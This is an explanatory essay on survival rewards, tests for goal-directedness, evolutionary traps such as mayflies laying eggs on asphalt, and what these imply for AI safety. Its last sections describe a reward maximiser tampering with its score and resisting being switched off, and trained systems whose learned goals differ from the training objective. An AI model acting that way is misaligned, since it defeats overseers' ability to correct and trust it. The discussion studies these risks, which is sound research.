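Some reward functions are more informative because researchers can derive them from the rules of a world before they see what evolves there. The simplest gives an agent a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, so the agent's expected return equals its expected lifespan in steps.

This is true only if later rewards count as much as early ones. A creature that survives each step with probability p lives for p/(1 − p) further steps on average, or 99 steps if p is 0.99 and 49 if p is 0.98. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the expected returns are 9.1 and 8.3. An agent trained with that discount would increase its expected return by only 9% if it doubled its expected lifespan.

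Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts instead from the probability of surviving a given number of steps, and derives the reward

rₜ = log P(Aₜ₊₁ = 1 | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t and A is 1 while the agent is alive. The logarithm is there because survival probabilities multiply, while reinforcement learning adds rewards up. If an agent passes through two states with survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it survives both with probability 0.72. The two rewards add up to −0.329, which is the logarithm of 0.72.

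A policy can usually lead to many different sequences of states. To deal with this, Yoshida uses the identity

log P(survival | π) = −F + KL

F is the variational free energy, named by analogy with a quantity in statistical physics. KL measures how much the sequences that the policy π produces differ from the ones we would see if we counted only the cases in which the agent survives. KL is never negative, so −F is at most the logarithm of the survival probability. Yoshida shows that −F equals the expected total reward, so an agent that maximises this reward raises a lower limit on its chance of survival.

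Raising the lower limit on the chance of survival does not always raise the chance itself. Suppose one plan always leads to a state where the agent has a 72% chance of survival. Another is equally likely to lead to a safe state or to one where the agent has a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 75%. The expected rewards are −0.329 and −0.347, so the agent would choose the first plan, even though the second gives it a better chance of survival.

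The derivation assumes that the survival probability is known, is never zero, and depends only on the current state. In Yoshida's experiment, an agent on a 3 by 3 grid had a battery with a level E between 0 and 100, and its reward was −(E − 60)²/1000, with a further penalty for eating a harmful object. The agent learned to survive, but this reward is highest at a battery level of 60, so Yoshida had in effect given the agent a set point. The formula converts survival probabilities into rewards, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

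A long life can also reduce an animal's number of offspring, as it would for the marsupials that die after mating. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore designed a reward that includes reproduction and relatives. They define the kinship k(i, j) between agents i and j as the fraction of their genes that match. At every step, agent i receives the sum of its kinship with all living agents, including itself. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the kin that will be alive at each later step, with distant steps discounted. Together, these rewards give a total of

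Rᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ k(i, j)

where the inner sum covers every agent j alive at step t + 1, and γ is the discount. The agent's death removes only its own contribution of 1 per step.

For example, suppose an old, infertile creature has two identical relatives that will go on living, and γ is 0.9. If the creature lives for five more steps, its total reward is about 24. If it dies now and its food allows the family to raise a third member, its total is 30, so it does better under this reward by dying.

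Agents trained with this kind of reward did learn to do so. Abrantes and colleagues put five families on a grid where agents needed food to live and reproduce, and could attack their neighbours. The agents first learned to attack everyone. Later they reproduced more but also killed many relatives, until they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them. Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with an evolutionary algorithm that scored policies by family size. When the researchers put two families of each kind in one world, the families trained with the kinship reward consistently drove the others to extinction.

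This is good evidence that the reward captures much of what selection would favour in that world, but it doesn't show that evolved creatures compute anything like that reward. The simulator calculated the reward from every agent's genes, including rewards for events after the agent's death, and each agent could sense how closely it was related to its neighbours. Abrantes and colleagues say that such a reward is possible only in a simulation, and that it is always aligned with fitness but might not be the best reward to learn from.

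Maximising an expected number of relatives can also be a poor way to keep a family going. Suppose one strategy triples a family each season with probability 0.6 and otherwise wipes it out, while another always multiplies it by 1.5. The risky strategy gives the larger expected family, because its average growth factor is 1.8. But a family that uses it has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten seasons. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that future work could reward the logarithm of the family's growth instead, which would make the penalty for extinction infinite.

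### Odds between a goal and a reflex

A reward derived from the rules of a world describes what selection favours. To find out whether a particular creature has a goal, an observer can compare how well different hypotheses predict its behaviour. Suppose a wall stands between the creature and its food, as in the blocked-path test. If its goal is to reach the food, it takes the detour with probability 0.9, but if it only follows the smell, it gets round the wall by luck with probability 0.1.

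The creature takes the detour in four trials out of five. Each detour favours the goal hypothesis by 9 to 1 and the one failure favours the reflex hypothesis by 9 to 1, so together the trials favour the goal hypothesis by 9³, or 729, to 1. If the observer started with odds of 1 to 100 for the goal hypothesis, the odds should now be about 7 to 1.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the creature failed in the first trial, got round the wall by luck in the second, and then repeated the same path out of habit. The first two results cancel out, and the other three add no evidence, so the odds are still 1 to 100. The experimenter should therefore use a new wall each time.

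Choosing a reward function after the trials is a mistake because someone could write one for each of the 32 possible sequences of detours and failures in five trials. If the observer considers all 32 equally likely beforehand, the sequence that occurred had a probability of 0.031. The goal hypothesis gave it a probability of 0.066, about twice as high. After 20 trials with the same share of detours, the goal hypothesis would be ahead by about 19 to 1. Each success supports a goal named in advance because the trial could have ended in failure.

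Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this kind of comparison into a general method in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They tested it on paths across a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" follows a rule that picks each move based on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. An "agent" tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route, but sometimes makes mistakes. The method averages over all rules for the device, and over all four goals and different error rates for the agent. It then compares the two using Bayes' theorem, starting from even odds.

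The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigns to a path. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
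| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, if its goal can change |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

An agent can be clumsy and still be clearly recognisable as one. The roundabout path gave stronger evidence than the direct one, probably because it was longer and hard to explain with a simple rule.

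The results depend heavily on which hypotheses the researchers included. For the path between two balloons, an agent that couldn't change its goal scored 92.1, much worse than the device. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the wall-following path lacks a purpose, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they considered. Neither the device nor the agent hypothesis explains random movement well, though the device hypothesis explains it better.

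This method also doesn't reveal what happens inside a system. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has a network that can play well by reacting only to the current position, without looking ahead. Yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. For a thermostat, "it keeps the room near the set temperature" is about as simple as "it switches on the heating when the room is cold", so neither description has much advantage.

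### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much a proposed goal helps to predict behaviour, compared with guessing at random. They first work out how imperfect maximisers of the goal would behave. For a single decision, such a maximiser picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the expected utility of the action. If β is zero, it chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best action. The score for one decision with n possible actions is

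average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n)

using the value of β that gives the highest score. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

For example, a mouse that can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome that the mouse cannot affect.

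A creature that takes the detour nine times out of ten scores 0.37 for the goal of reaching food, and so does one that takes it only one time in ten. The scores are equal because β can be negative, so reliable failure counts as much as reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. An observer needs that correction to tell whether a creature has a particular preference.

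One experiment measured how goal-directed policies were on a 4 by 10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent's actions became more random. The score for the designed reward also fell as the goal area grew, even though the agents still behaved optimally. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, because many policies succeed. Likewise, in a world where almost any behaviour keeps a creature alive, a long life is poor evidence that its behaviour is directed at survival.

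When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a goal of only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was optimal for. So even an agent that perfectly maximises a designed reward can look as if it has a narrower goal.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome T only through intermediate variables S, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. On the creature's grid, energy alone determines when it dies and when it copies itself, so some goal about its energy levels will explain its behaviour at least as well as any goal about survival or copies. By this measure, nobody could show that the creature aims at survival rather than energy just by watching it live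 normally.

The measure has other limits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the world. Computing the score also requires trying other policies in the same world, so a recording of the creature's behaviour isn't enough. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the world and watching how the creature responds might help separate real goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour.

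### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a test of this kind in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau's method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that the method has little evidence to use when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, even though such a simple system can adapt.

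In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Because of ice, the mouse reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and slides to the opposite side the other 25%. Choosing right gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it 30%. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, or so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, left becomes the better choice. The mouse passes the test if it switches after enough trials to learn about the change.

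The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from either side. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure for finding a system's decisions and goals. They prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, one of which is that agents make the best possible choice in every altered version of the world.

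An experimenter could reverse the controls on the creature's grid, so that a step north takes the creature south. A creature with only reflexes would walk away from its food until it starved. One that could also learn to predict heat would adapt to a new warning light, but not to a change in where withdrawing takes it. A creature with the evolved value signal E would learn to reverse its movements, because each step away from the food lowers E by 0.11.

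The experimenter could then test whether this creature aims at survival. Suppose the simulator keeps it alive and prevents it from copying itself, whatever its energy. If it still changes its behaviour when some foods start to drain energy, it values energy for its own sake. It would change its behaviour, because E depends on energy and smell but not on whether the creature will live. The intervention separates energy from survival, which observing the creature's normal life could not do.

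Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and its design process together therefore count as an agent, although the thermostat alone doesn't. The same is usually true of a reinforcement learning policy that is fixed after training.

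Similarly, the creature with only reflexes fails the test by itself, but if the controls stayed reversed for many generations, selection would favour mutants that responded to smells in the opposite way. The lineage can adapt in a way the individual can't, but that doesn't mean it maximises survival, because selection can also make a population worse off, as in the food game.

The creature may still have an implicit preference for cool cells, but that preference depends on how withdrawing affected its ancestors. A creature that can learn a new way to reach cool cells after its controls change has a more robust preference, and "it tries to stay cool" predicts its behaviour in more situations.

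The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the creature leaves out E and energy but includes smell, the procedure may identify smell as the goal. This is a weaker form of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, because once the variables are fixed, an experiment can still show that a proposed goal is wrong. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition for "functional agency" in AI systems, which concerns how a system behaves rather than what, if anything, it experiences.

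### Two animats with the same score

Albantakis argues instead that whether a system has goals depends on its internal causal structure, not its behaviour. Albantakis compares two of the animats, digital creatures that evolved to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Albantakis and colleagues had evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced animats with perfect scores.

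Both animats in the comparison solved the task perfectly, so their scores would not tell them apart. In one, signals travelled only forwards, from the sensors towards the motors, while in the other, two elements between the sensors and the motors also influenced each other. Kenton and colleagues' test would not distinguish them either. Neither animat could learn during its life, so each would fail the test on its own, and evolution could adapt either kind if the task changed.

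Albantakis distinguishes the two networks by their integrated information, Φ. This is roughly how much the parts of a system constrain one another, based on what is lost when the system is divided in the least damaging way. If signals travel only forwards, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero. The two elements that influence each other have a Φ above zero. According to Albantakis, they form a unit with its own causal boundary, while the other network is only a series of switches that an observer has chosen to group together and so has no unit that a goal could belong to.

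An observer might find that the state of an animat's network is correlated with the size of a block, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information. The observer also chooses which features to look for. In a similar task, animats with ten internal elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about such features beyond what their sensors registered at the time.

Albantakis doesn't claim that the integrated animat has goals, and expects real goals to require far more mechanisms than its two connected elements can provide. Integration also gave no clear advantage in this task, since only 6 of the 13 successful populations evolved networks with feedback. When the task was harder and needed more memory, the animats evolved more integrated networks. Albantakis suggests that integrated networks need fewer elements and connections to perform the same task.

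However, integration is a poor guide to whether a system optimises anything. Albantakis accepts that a network without feedback could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements. For example, an engineer could use only forward connections to build the creature that looks one step ahead with its world model. The network would make four predictions in parallel, evaluate each one, and compare the results. Its Φ would be zero, although it chooses by comparing the value of outcomes. Two elements that only switch each other on and off could have a Φ above zero without evaluating anything.

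Φ may still be relevant to whether anything matters to a system from its own point of view, but only if integrated information theory, on which Albantakis relies, is correct. A more useful test of whether a creature computes a preference would be to change the part that seems to evaluate outcomes and see whether its choices change as expected. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they altered the Sokoban network's plans.

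## Where evolved behaviour fails to serve survival

Kenton and colleagues propose finding out what an agent pursues by changing what its actions do and seeing whether it adapts. People have accidentally run similar tests on wild animals by building roads, stocking fish ponds and letting plastic drift out to sea. Many animals keep doing what worked for their ancestors, even when it now destroys their eggs or starves their young.

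### Behaviour inherited from the past

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that evolved behaviour can fail because selection shaped it in past environments. An organism has all its genes at conception, before it meets the world it will live in, so its inherited responses can reflect only conditions that its ancestors met. Present conditions supply the inputs, but the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", and these serve it well only as far as its surroundings resemble those of its ancestors.

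Tooby and Cosmides accept that some of these programs seek goals, because they adjust behaviour until the world matches a state the organism represents internally. But they think it is a mistake to assume that this state is high fitness just because selection favours high fitness.

They describe the environment that shaped an adaptation as a statistical composite of what the ancestors encountered, weighted by how often they encountered it and how much it affected their fitness. Suppose 95% of food smells on the creature's grid came from food for 1,000 generations, and only 20% did for the next ten. Averaged over all 1,010 generations, 94.3% of food smells came from food. The last ten generations would count for more if following smells killed many creatures, but inherited behaviour would still mostly fit the older environment.

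The paper's main human example is incest avoidance. People who spend their early childhood together usually feel little sexual interest in each other as adults. Among our ancestors, children raised together were often close relatives, so this response reduced inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children were raised together in small groups, and they also grew up to avoid each other as partners. They did so even though it prevented no inbreeding, because the response depends on a shared childhood rather than on kinship.

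Other biologists at the time explained behaviour by its present effect on fitness. Robin Dunbar proposed that the varied social strategies within a species come from applying one rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared, in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides replied that flexible behaviour also requires an inherited mechanism. In one species of cleaner fish, each fish starts life as a female and turns male when it becomes the largest in its group. The fish needs only a rule about size to do this and does not have to calculate how many offspring it will have.

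They also complain that a determined researcher can always find some present benefit in a behaviour. For example, one could argue that strangers make better partners than kibbutz companions because they are easier to deceive. Their own method has a related weakness, since they partly infer past conditions from the adaptations those conditions are meant to explain. They expect comparisons across many adaptations and species to remove this circularity. Researchers who simulate evolution can avoid it by recording every encounter.

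The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the pair's best-known summary, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) made the phrase familiar in the field of AI risk. The usual example is taste. Human taste buds still favour sugar and fat, which were scarce for our ancestors, even in people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins. If taste buds tracked fitness, these people would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

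Critics object that organisms can both execute evolved instructions and maximise fitness, just as a chess program maximises the value of its position by executing instructions. But the program calculates that value and uses it to compare moves, whereas a taste bud doesn't calculate fitness. A critic could still maintain that organisms maximise expected fitness, using expectations that were right for their ancestors. That claim is testable if it requires organisms to revise those expectations when they prove wrong. Otherwise it fits every possible behaviour, like a reward function written to fit the behaviour afterwards.

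### Eggs laid on roads

Animals are in an ecological trap when they choose a habitat where their fitness is lower than it would be elsewhere. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* suggests that the most compelling examples may be water insects that lay eggs on artificial surfaces.

Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied one such trap beside a stream near Budapest. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal direction. Dark, smooth asphalt polarises light in the same way. To find out whether this was what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, each 1 by 2 metres, and varied their order at random. They then counted how many mayflies landed on a patch 10 cm square in 30 seconds.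 Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Species | Number of counts | Landings on shiny black plastic | Landings on other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 14 | 530 | Shiny white plastic 10, aluminium foil 4 |
| *Epeorus silvicola* | 8 | 117 | Shiny white plastic 2, aluminium foil 0 |
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 10 | 217 | Slightly shiny black cloth 38, matt white cloth 3 |
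| *Epeorus silvicola* | 5 | 241 | Matt black cloth 1, matt white cloth 0 |

Neither shininess nor darkness alone can explain the choice, because the mayflies ignored the shiny white plastic and foil as well as the matt black cloth. The slightly shiny black cloth polarised light weakly and attracted a few of them. The researchers found no temperature differences where they measured the plastic sheets and foil. Polarisation is therefore the best explanation. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of the eggs laid on asphalt survive.

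At a bridge over the Danube, a second inherited response makes the trap worse. Females of another mayfly species fly upstream before laying, which offsets the downstream drift of their eggs and larvae. In *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015) found that the bridge's lamps drew these females up from the river and that the asphalt below them then reflected polarised light. About 99% of the dead insects on the bridge were female.

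To separate the two attractions, the researchers placed polarised and unpolarised lights of equal intensity above the river. They counted about 150,000 mayflies in 1,500 photographs from four evenings, though the same insect could appear in more than one photograph. The polarised light attracted five to ten times as many mayflies as the unpolarised light. The bridge hardly shortens the adults' lives, since they would have died by morning anyway, but it destroys their offspring.

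Few dry surfaces would have reflected polarised light before people built roads. This fits a prediction, reported by National Geographic (2013), that traps work better the more closely they resemble a cue that used to be reliable. Other animals can also be the cue. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish sometimes settle on dead coral, which they usually avoid, because adults are living there.

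The closest natural case to the creature on the grid is that of seabirds that find food by smell and eat plastic. Savoca, Wohlfeil and colleagues (2016) investigated why these birds eat it in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*. They left beads of three common plastics in the sea off California, as described in Science News' *Ocean plastic emits chemical that tricks seabirds into eating trash*. The beads came to smell of dimethyl sulfide, a chemical these birds use to find prey. Species that follow this smell are nearly six times as likely to eat plastic as species that don't, according to *Why do seabirds eat plastic?* (2016).

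This is weaker evidence than the mayfly experiments. The comparison is between species, which differ in other ways too, and it doesn't show that the smell made any particular bird eat plastic. It also doesn't measure how much the plastic reduces the birds' fitness.

### One smell, four creatures

Suppose that 95% of the food smells on the grid used to come from food, but only 20% do now because empty husks give off the same smell. Walking to a smell takes 15 steps and uses 15 units of energy, and a meal adds 60. Each walk used to gain an average of 0.95 × 60 − 15 = 42 units, but now loses an average of 3, since 0.20 × 60 − 15 = −3. The creature can instead spend 15 steps grazing on moss, which has no smell and adds a net 5 units.

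The table compares four creatures over 300 steps, enough for 20 walks or spells of grazing. The reflex creature comes across a smell half the time and always walks to it; otherwise it grazes. The learner inherits a fixed value for reaching a smell and has learned where smells are common. One planner has the same inherited value as the learner, while the other values energy and has learned how often smells lead to food.

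| Creature | Walks to smells, old world | Energy gained, old world | Walks to smells, new world | Energy gained, new world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 10 | 470 | 10 | 20 |
| Learner that values the smell | 20 | 840 | 20 | −60 |
| Planner that values the smell | 20 | 840 | 20 | −60 |
| Planner that values energy | 20 | 840 | 0 | 100 |

In the old world, the learner and both planners behave identically, so selection could not have favoured valuing energy over valuing the smell. This is how a cue becomes a proxy for fitness. The difference in values already exists, but it affects behaviour only after the husks appear.

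In the new world, the reflex creature survives because it is bad at finding smells. It can't stop itself approaching a smell it notices, just as the pigeons couldn't entirely stop pecking when pecking lost them food, but it often fails to notice a smell and grazes instead. The learner starves because it has become good at finding smells. The planner with the same value may correctly predict that four out of five smells will lead to no food, but it makes the same choice because it values reaching the smell, not eating.

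These results depend on the numbers. If 30% of smells still led to food, each walk would gain 3 units. The learner would then gain 60 units over 300 steps, which is less than the reflex creature's 80 but enough to live on. So a more capable creature can end up further from survival than a simple one, but only if it inherits a value that no longer matches what helps it survive, and pursuing that value does harm in its situation. Values can also be distorted from the start, as the evaluators in Batali and Grundy's worlds were.

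The planner that values energy also needs time to learn that the world has changed. Walking to a smell is better than grazing if more than a third of smells lead to food. Suppose the planner inherits a belief equivalent to remembering 20 smells, 19 of which led to food, and adds each new encounter to the count. Its estimate would fall below a third only after about 93 encounters. It would starve before then, because those encounters would lose it about 280 units of energy. If the inherited belief carries the weight of only two encounters, the planner needs about ten new encounters and loses about 30 units.

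A strong inherited belief is an advantage while the world stays the same, because a run of bad luck won't drive the creature away from good food. Selection in a stable world may therefore produce planners that take too long to change their minds in a new one. Tooby and Cosmides similarly argue that human planning relies on inherited ways of sorting new situations into familiar kinds, even though it seems to free people from the past.

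### When the learning rule is out of date

Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019) note in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that biologists commonly expect learning to help animals cope with rapid changes that people cause. It often can, provided the animal survives its mistakes. The red-necked grebe, a water bird that lives for many years, has several chances to breed and learn from the result, whereas a mayfly lays its eggs only once.

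Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, followed grebes on fish ponds in eastern Poland from 1996 to 2014. Farmers stocked some ponds with newly hatched carp, which were too small to feed the adult birds in spring but grew into plentiful food for chicks. Other ponds, stocked with year-old carp, offered the adults some small fish in spring, but the carp soon grew too large for chicks to swallow and reduced the insects and amphibians the chicks could have eaten. Many broods in these ponds died.

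The grebes learned from breeding on bad ponds. In 40 cases, a pair that had bred on a bad pond returned to the area the next year, and in 33 of these it moved to another pond. Grebes on good ponds moved in only 12 of 53 cases. Most of the birds that left bad ponds chose well, since 25 of the 33 new ponds had been good the year before. Observers saw some of the birds visiting their future ponds during or just after the failed season.

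But only seven of the 33 moves led to a pond that was good that year, because the farmers often changed which fish they put in each pond. Of the 40 bad ponds, 21 became good the next year, and 18 of the 33 moves were away from these ponds. The birds that moved would have done better if they had ignored what they had learned and stayed where they were.

Kloskowski attributes this to the birds' rule of staying after success and moving after failure. The rule works if a pond that is good one year is usually good the next, as natural ponds probably were. The study followed single moves, and most of the birds' breeding histories were incomplete, so it can't show how well each bird would have learned over a lifetime. Some birds may also have left the area. Even so, the grebes lost chicks because they had inherited the wrong assumption about how quickly ponds change, which shows that learning can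 fail when nothing is wrong with what the animal values.

Better learning and planning can correct mistaken beliefs about how to get something, if the evidence arrives in time and the agent interprets it correctly, but they don't correct a poor inherited value, so the planning creature would walk round a wall to reach poison. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes many systems as having a fast inner learner that may be misguided and a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, that keeps it in check. On the grid, a mutant that ignored smells would gain 100 units in the time the reflex creature gained 20, so its descendants would probably take over, provided the mutant appeared before the population died out.

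### The dispute over human evolution

People who work on AI disagree about whether humans are an example of the same problem. According to *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution first gave organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, and later gave animals drives such as hunger, which they find their own ways to satisfy. Training an AI system might similarly produce a capable agent with its own drives, but it is unclear how far those drives would differ from what the training rewarded.

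Yudkowsky and others see humans as a warning about AI training. Selection long favoured whatever left more copies of genes, yet people who understand this rarely adopt it as their goal. They use contraception, and few men compete to donate sperm, although donating is an easy way to have many biological children. Since selection for one outcome produced minds that want other things, training an AI system hard on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will have that objective as its goal. Any mismatch might remain hidden until the system is capable enough to find new options, as people did when they invented contraception.

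A strong reply is that selection could never have produced people who wanted inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept until 1964. The closest things a brain could inherit were drives towards food, sex and caring for children, whereas a modern AI system can represent its designers' objective during training. This explains part of the difference between humans and AI systems. But people have now had the concept for decades, and understanding it has led few of them to want inclusive fitness.

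Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison between evolution and AI training is wrong. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up the brain's learning rules and simple inner rewards, and the brain then acquires most of a person's values during life. Evolution could adjust this arrangement only once a generation, and genes did not pass on what parents had learned. But engineers adjust an AI system's network directly and very often, in response to what it has just done. Pope therefore thinks AI training is more like one person's learning, and people do tend to value what their inner rewards reinforced.

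Pope also argues that someone who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. That person's brain was not trained in the ancestral world and then moved to a modern city, so Pope rejects the idea that modern tastes show a goal going wrong in a new environment.

Pope's objection is a good reason not to use human evolution to estimate how likely AI training is to go wrong. But human evolution still refutes the general claim that selecting for an outcome always produces agents that pursue it, because a single counterexample is enough, however unusual the process. The objection also applies much less to agents like the creature on the grid, because selection acts on their inherited settings through births and deaths, much as it did in human evolution, and designers don't directly correct what the agents learn. Ackley and Littman's agents have the same two levels that Pope describes in the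 brain, with an inherited evaluation that trains behaviour during life.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Selection works on populations by trying out many imperfect individuals, so he judges the outcome by how the species has done rather than by whether each person pursues fitness. By that measure, humans are a great success, because they evolved powerful brains without going extinct and now number more than eight billion. He points out that archaeologists could have found traces of earlier species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, but they have found none. He also argues that building an exact representation of fitness into a small brain would have been poor engineering. Samuelson and Swinkels's result supports this, since the best inherited values for an agent with limited understanding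 generally differ from fitness.

The strongest reply is that human success so far fits many different objectives equally well. Human history is what one would expect from selection either for copies of DNA molecules or for copies of the same information in any form. If people one day replaced their bodies with computer simulations, the first objective would fail completely, but the second might be met better than ever. A large population also doesn't show what its members want. Much of its growth came from better food and medicine, and many people who can choose how many children to have choose few. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be here to examine it if humans had already died out.

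Cannell answers, correctly, that predictions of future failure are not evidence, so human evolution is not yet an example of a capable species destroying itself through misplaced goals. But we can't conclude from past success that human goals will keep serving fitness once people have new options. Until the husks appeared on the grid, the smell-seeking learner gained as much energy as the planner that valued energy.

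## What leaving out the reward function changes for AI safety

The dispute over human evolution is about whether a capable agent's goals will keep matching the process that shaped them. Some AI researchers hope to avoid this problem by building systems that don't maximise a reward. This removes one danger, because the agent has no score to cheat on. But selection continues wherever some variants are copied and others discarded, whether by people or by circumstances.

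### No score to tamper with

Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows a clean floor. The robot could get the reward by cleaning, by putting a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera, or by breaking into the computer that stores the score. The last method, taking control of the reward mechanism, is called reward tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, where tampering is feasible, a reward maximiser's best strategy is to tamper and then protect itself. If cleaning brings a reward of 1 a day, but the robot could give itself a reward of 100, it has a reason to take control of the score and to stop anyone from switching the robot off.

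A system with no reward function has no reward score to seize, but an agent with an evolved value signal could still fool its own evaluation. If the creature on the grid could raise its own energy reading from 40 to 100, its evaluation E would rise by 0.6 without a meal. It would learn to do this instead of eating and would starve, so selection would work against the trick. But people usually supply an AI system with electricity whatever it does, so a machine that fooled its own evaluation might keep running. Loopholes can also remain without any score, as the Space Invaders players showed when they spared the last alien.

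### Whether trained agents pursue reward

How much removing the reward function improves safety depends on whether agents would have pursued reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that they generally wouldn't. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would leave rubbish on the floor if it could get the reward anyway.

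The argument rests on what reward does to a neural network during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, each action changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = αR∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward R and the learning rate α only set the size of the change. Suppose a single weight determines the probability that the robot picks up a can, currently 50%. With α at 0.1 and a reward of 1, picking up the can raises the weight by 0.05 and the probability to about 51.2%. After many such rewards the robot will pick up almost every can, although its network never receives R as an input and doesn't have to represent it.

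Turner adds that an untrained robot is unlikely to have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. If it always works in a blue room, training could just as well strengthen thoughts about blue walls. Once the robot cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the reward button, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only if it explores far more than a real agent could survive.

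The first of two good objections is that some agents predict how much reward each plan will bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction. Such an agent optimises predicted reward by construction, much as the creature with a world model optimises E. In 2023, Turner added a note saying that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, so it doesn't rule this case out. But the ability to plan doesn't by itself make an agent optimise reward, because it can plan for other things. Many people, for example, would refuse a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences.

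The other objection, which Turner partly accepts, is that training on many kinds of task favours a habit of working out what earns reward. If training covers ten kinds of task, this habit helps with all ten, while a liking for tidy floors helps with only one. Turner replies that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. That is true, but one general habit may be easier to learn than ten separate ones, so the objection matters most for systems trained on almost everything.

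Turner's argument also implies that leaving out the reward has limited benefits for designers. If trained agents mostly pursue things that accompanied reward during training, the main danger comes from those learned goals, which other ways of selecting agents could also produce.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

An earlier form of this worry is mesa-optimisation, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Training searches for a network that performs well, and it may find one that itself searches for good plans, as happened with the Sokoban agent. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and its goal may differ from the one used in training.

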